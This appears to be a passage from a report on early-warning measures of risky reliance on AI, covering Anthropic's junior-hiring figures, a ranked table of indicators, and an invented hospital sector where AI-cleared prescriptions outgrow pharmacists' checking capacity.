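Anthropic is a poor guide to how soon other firms will change. It builds the agents it uses, and its headcount tripled within a year, according to Park. It also sells those agents, so it gains if other companies decide they should work the same way. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

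The study is more useful for showing which measures move first. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. By mid-2026, junior roles made up only 6% of open technical positions. The junior share had therefore fallen furthest among openings and least among total staff.

In a slower-growing company, the gap between the junior share of new hires and the junior share of headcount would be wider. Take a department of 1,000 people, of whom 21% are junior. If it doubles in size and 9% of its new hires are junior, the junior share of headcount falls to 15%. If it grows by only 5% with the same mix of new hires, the share falls to 20.4%. These figures ignore promotions and departures, but they show why job openings are a better early measure than headcount.

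Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) provides some evidence of the same pattern elsewhere. It includes interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Because these companies are Anthropic's customers, the interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that anyone who watches only layoffs could miss the change. Hochstein points out that if software companies stop hiring junior engineers, they will eventually run out of senior ones.

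### A ranking of measures

The table ranks measures by how directly they detect risky reliance and whether they leave time to fix it. Except for the forecasts' six months, the lead times are judgments, because nobody has tracked these measures up to a failure.

| Rank | Measure | What it detects | Likely lead time | Main false alarm | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff still able to do the task | Lost skills | A year or more | Staff are out of practice but recover in days | Employers, professional bodies |
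| 2 | Checking capacity | Decisions outrunning review | Months | Longer outputs that nobody needs to check | Employers |
| 3 | Fallback tests passed | Services that firms can't replace | Weeks to months | A small fault, such as an expired password | Employers, some supervisors |
| 4 | Junior job openings | A future shortage of experienced staff | Several years | A general hiring slump | Employers, job sites |
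| 5 | Delegated share of tasks | Work moving from people to AI | Months to a year | A new classifier, or delegation of trivial tasks | AI providers, employers |
| 6 | Supplier concentration | How far one failure would spread | Unknown | A price change, if measured by spending | AI providers, payment companies, supervisors |
| 7 | Firms' forecasts of AI use | Growth in adoption | Six months | Overoptimism, as in 2023 | Census Bureau |
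| 8 | Spend per employee | Growth in intensity | Unclear | Price cuts, holidays, late bills | Payment companies |

The top three measures are also the hardest to get, because employers have to run tests or record how their staff spend time. Payment companies can publish spend per employee every month at little cost, which helps explain why this measure gets more attention.

The delegated share should count only tasks that AI completes and no person does. Using AI for part of a task is much more common. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but that figure is weak evidence of how much of it they handed over. Providers can estimate delegation from their logs, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people who automate most also expect AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year. But providers can't see which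 tasks would cause harm if they went wrong. Ramp's weekend data can't provide this information either, since they show when firms use AI but not who makes the decisions.

Firms can game even the best measures. A manager could double the firm's reported capacity to check decisions by telling reviewers to spend one minute on each instead of two. One defense is to slip known errors into the review queue and record how many the reviewers catch. A firm could also send only its best employees to a skills test, so the tester should choose at random which employees take it.

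### An invented hospital sector

An invented country has 60 hospitals, each handling 500 prescriptions a day. Pharmacists used to check every prescription for wrong doses and dangerous combinations. All 60 hospitals now use AI to clear some prescriptions, so their adoption rate is 100% and can't rise further.

A pharmacist takes two minutes to decide on a prescription or to check the AI's decision. In January, the AI clears 150 prescriptions a day at each hospital, and pharmacists have eight hours to check them, enough for 240, so checking capacity is 160% of the AI's volume. By July the AI clears 250 a day, and capacity is 96%. By the following January it clears 350, and the hospitals have cut checking time to six hours, enough for 180, so capacity is 51%.

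The health regulator collects the other measures too. The table shows what happens if it takes no action.

| Measure | January | July | Next January | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists who pass a test without AI | 92% | 90% | 84% | Below 85% | Each pharmacist works one shift a month without AI |
| Checking capacity | 160% | 96% | 51% | Below 120% | Hospitals stop delegating more prescriptions |
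| Hospitals that pass a fallback test | 54 | 51 | 33 | Below 48 | Failing hospitals fix the problem and retest in 30 days |
| Junior pharmacist openings | 40 | 26 | 22 | Down 30% since the first January | Government funds training posts |
| Prescriptions cleared by AI | 30% | 50% | 70% | Up 15 points in six months | Regulator audits checking capacity at once |
| Hospitals relying on the largest model supplier | 27 | 33 | 45 | More than 30 | Hospitals test the loss of that supplier together |
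| AI spending per pharmacy employee | $40 | $42 | $33 | A 20% change in six months | Regulator compares prices and volume |

Checking capacity, junior openings, the delegated share and supplier concentration all cross their thresholds in July. Spending has risen by only 5% by then, and it doesn't cross its threshold until the following January, when it has fallen by 21%. Spending fell because prices dropped, and the AI was clearing more prescriptions than ever, but a regulator who watched only spending might conclude that hospitals were using AI less.

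The number of errors that reach patients grows much faster than the number of prescriptions that the AI clears. Let $N$ be the number it clears each day, $e$ its error rate, $c$ the share that pharmacists check and $d$ the share of errors they catch when they check. The number of missed errors per day is

$$N e\,(1 - cd).$$

Suppose the AI makes errors in 2 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and pharmacists catch 80% of the errors in the prescriptions they check. In the first January, the AI clears 9,000 prescriptions a day across the country, and about four errors a day get through. By July, about seven do. By the next January, the AI clears 21,000 a day and pharmacists check only about half of them, so about 25 errors get through. Missed errors have risen nearly sevenfold in a year in which the AI's workload slightly more than doubled.

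Checking a prescription takes as long as deciding it, so checking capacity also shows whether a hospital could switch the AI off. Pharmacists would need 16.7 hours a day to handle all 500 prescriptions by hand. In the first January, they spend 11.7 hours on prescriptions that the AI doesn't clear and have eight hours for checking. The total of 19.7 hours is enough to handle every prescription without the AI. In July the total is 16.3 hours, which is slightly too few. By the next January it is only 11 hours, so if the hospital discovered a fault in the model, it would have to leave a third of its prescriptions waiting or keep using a model it no longer trusted.

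The regulator should therefore act in July, starting with the pause on further delegation, which costs little and is easy to reverse. It should investigate the fall in junior openings before paying for training posts. If openings for nurses and technicians fell just as much, a budget freeze is a more likely cause than AI. The joint test of the largest supplier needs more preparation, and hospitals could run it on copies of old prescriptions to protect patients.

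The regulator also needs a rule for ending the pause. It could let a hospital delegate more once its checking capacity has stayed above 120% for three months and its pharmacists have caught at least 80% of the planted errors. At 250 AI-cleared prescriptions a day, a hospital would need ten hours of checking time a day to reach 120%, two more than it has in July.
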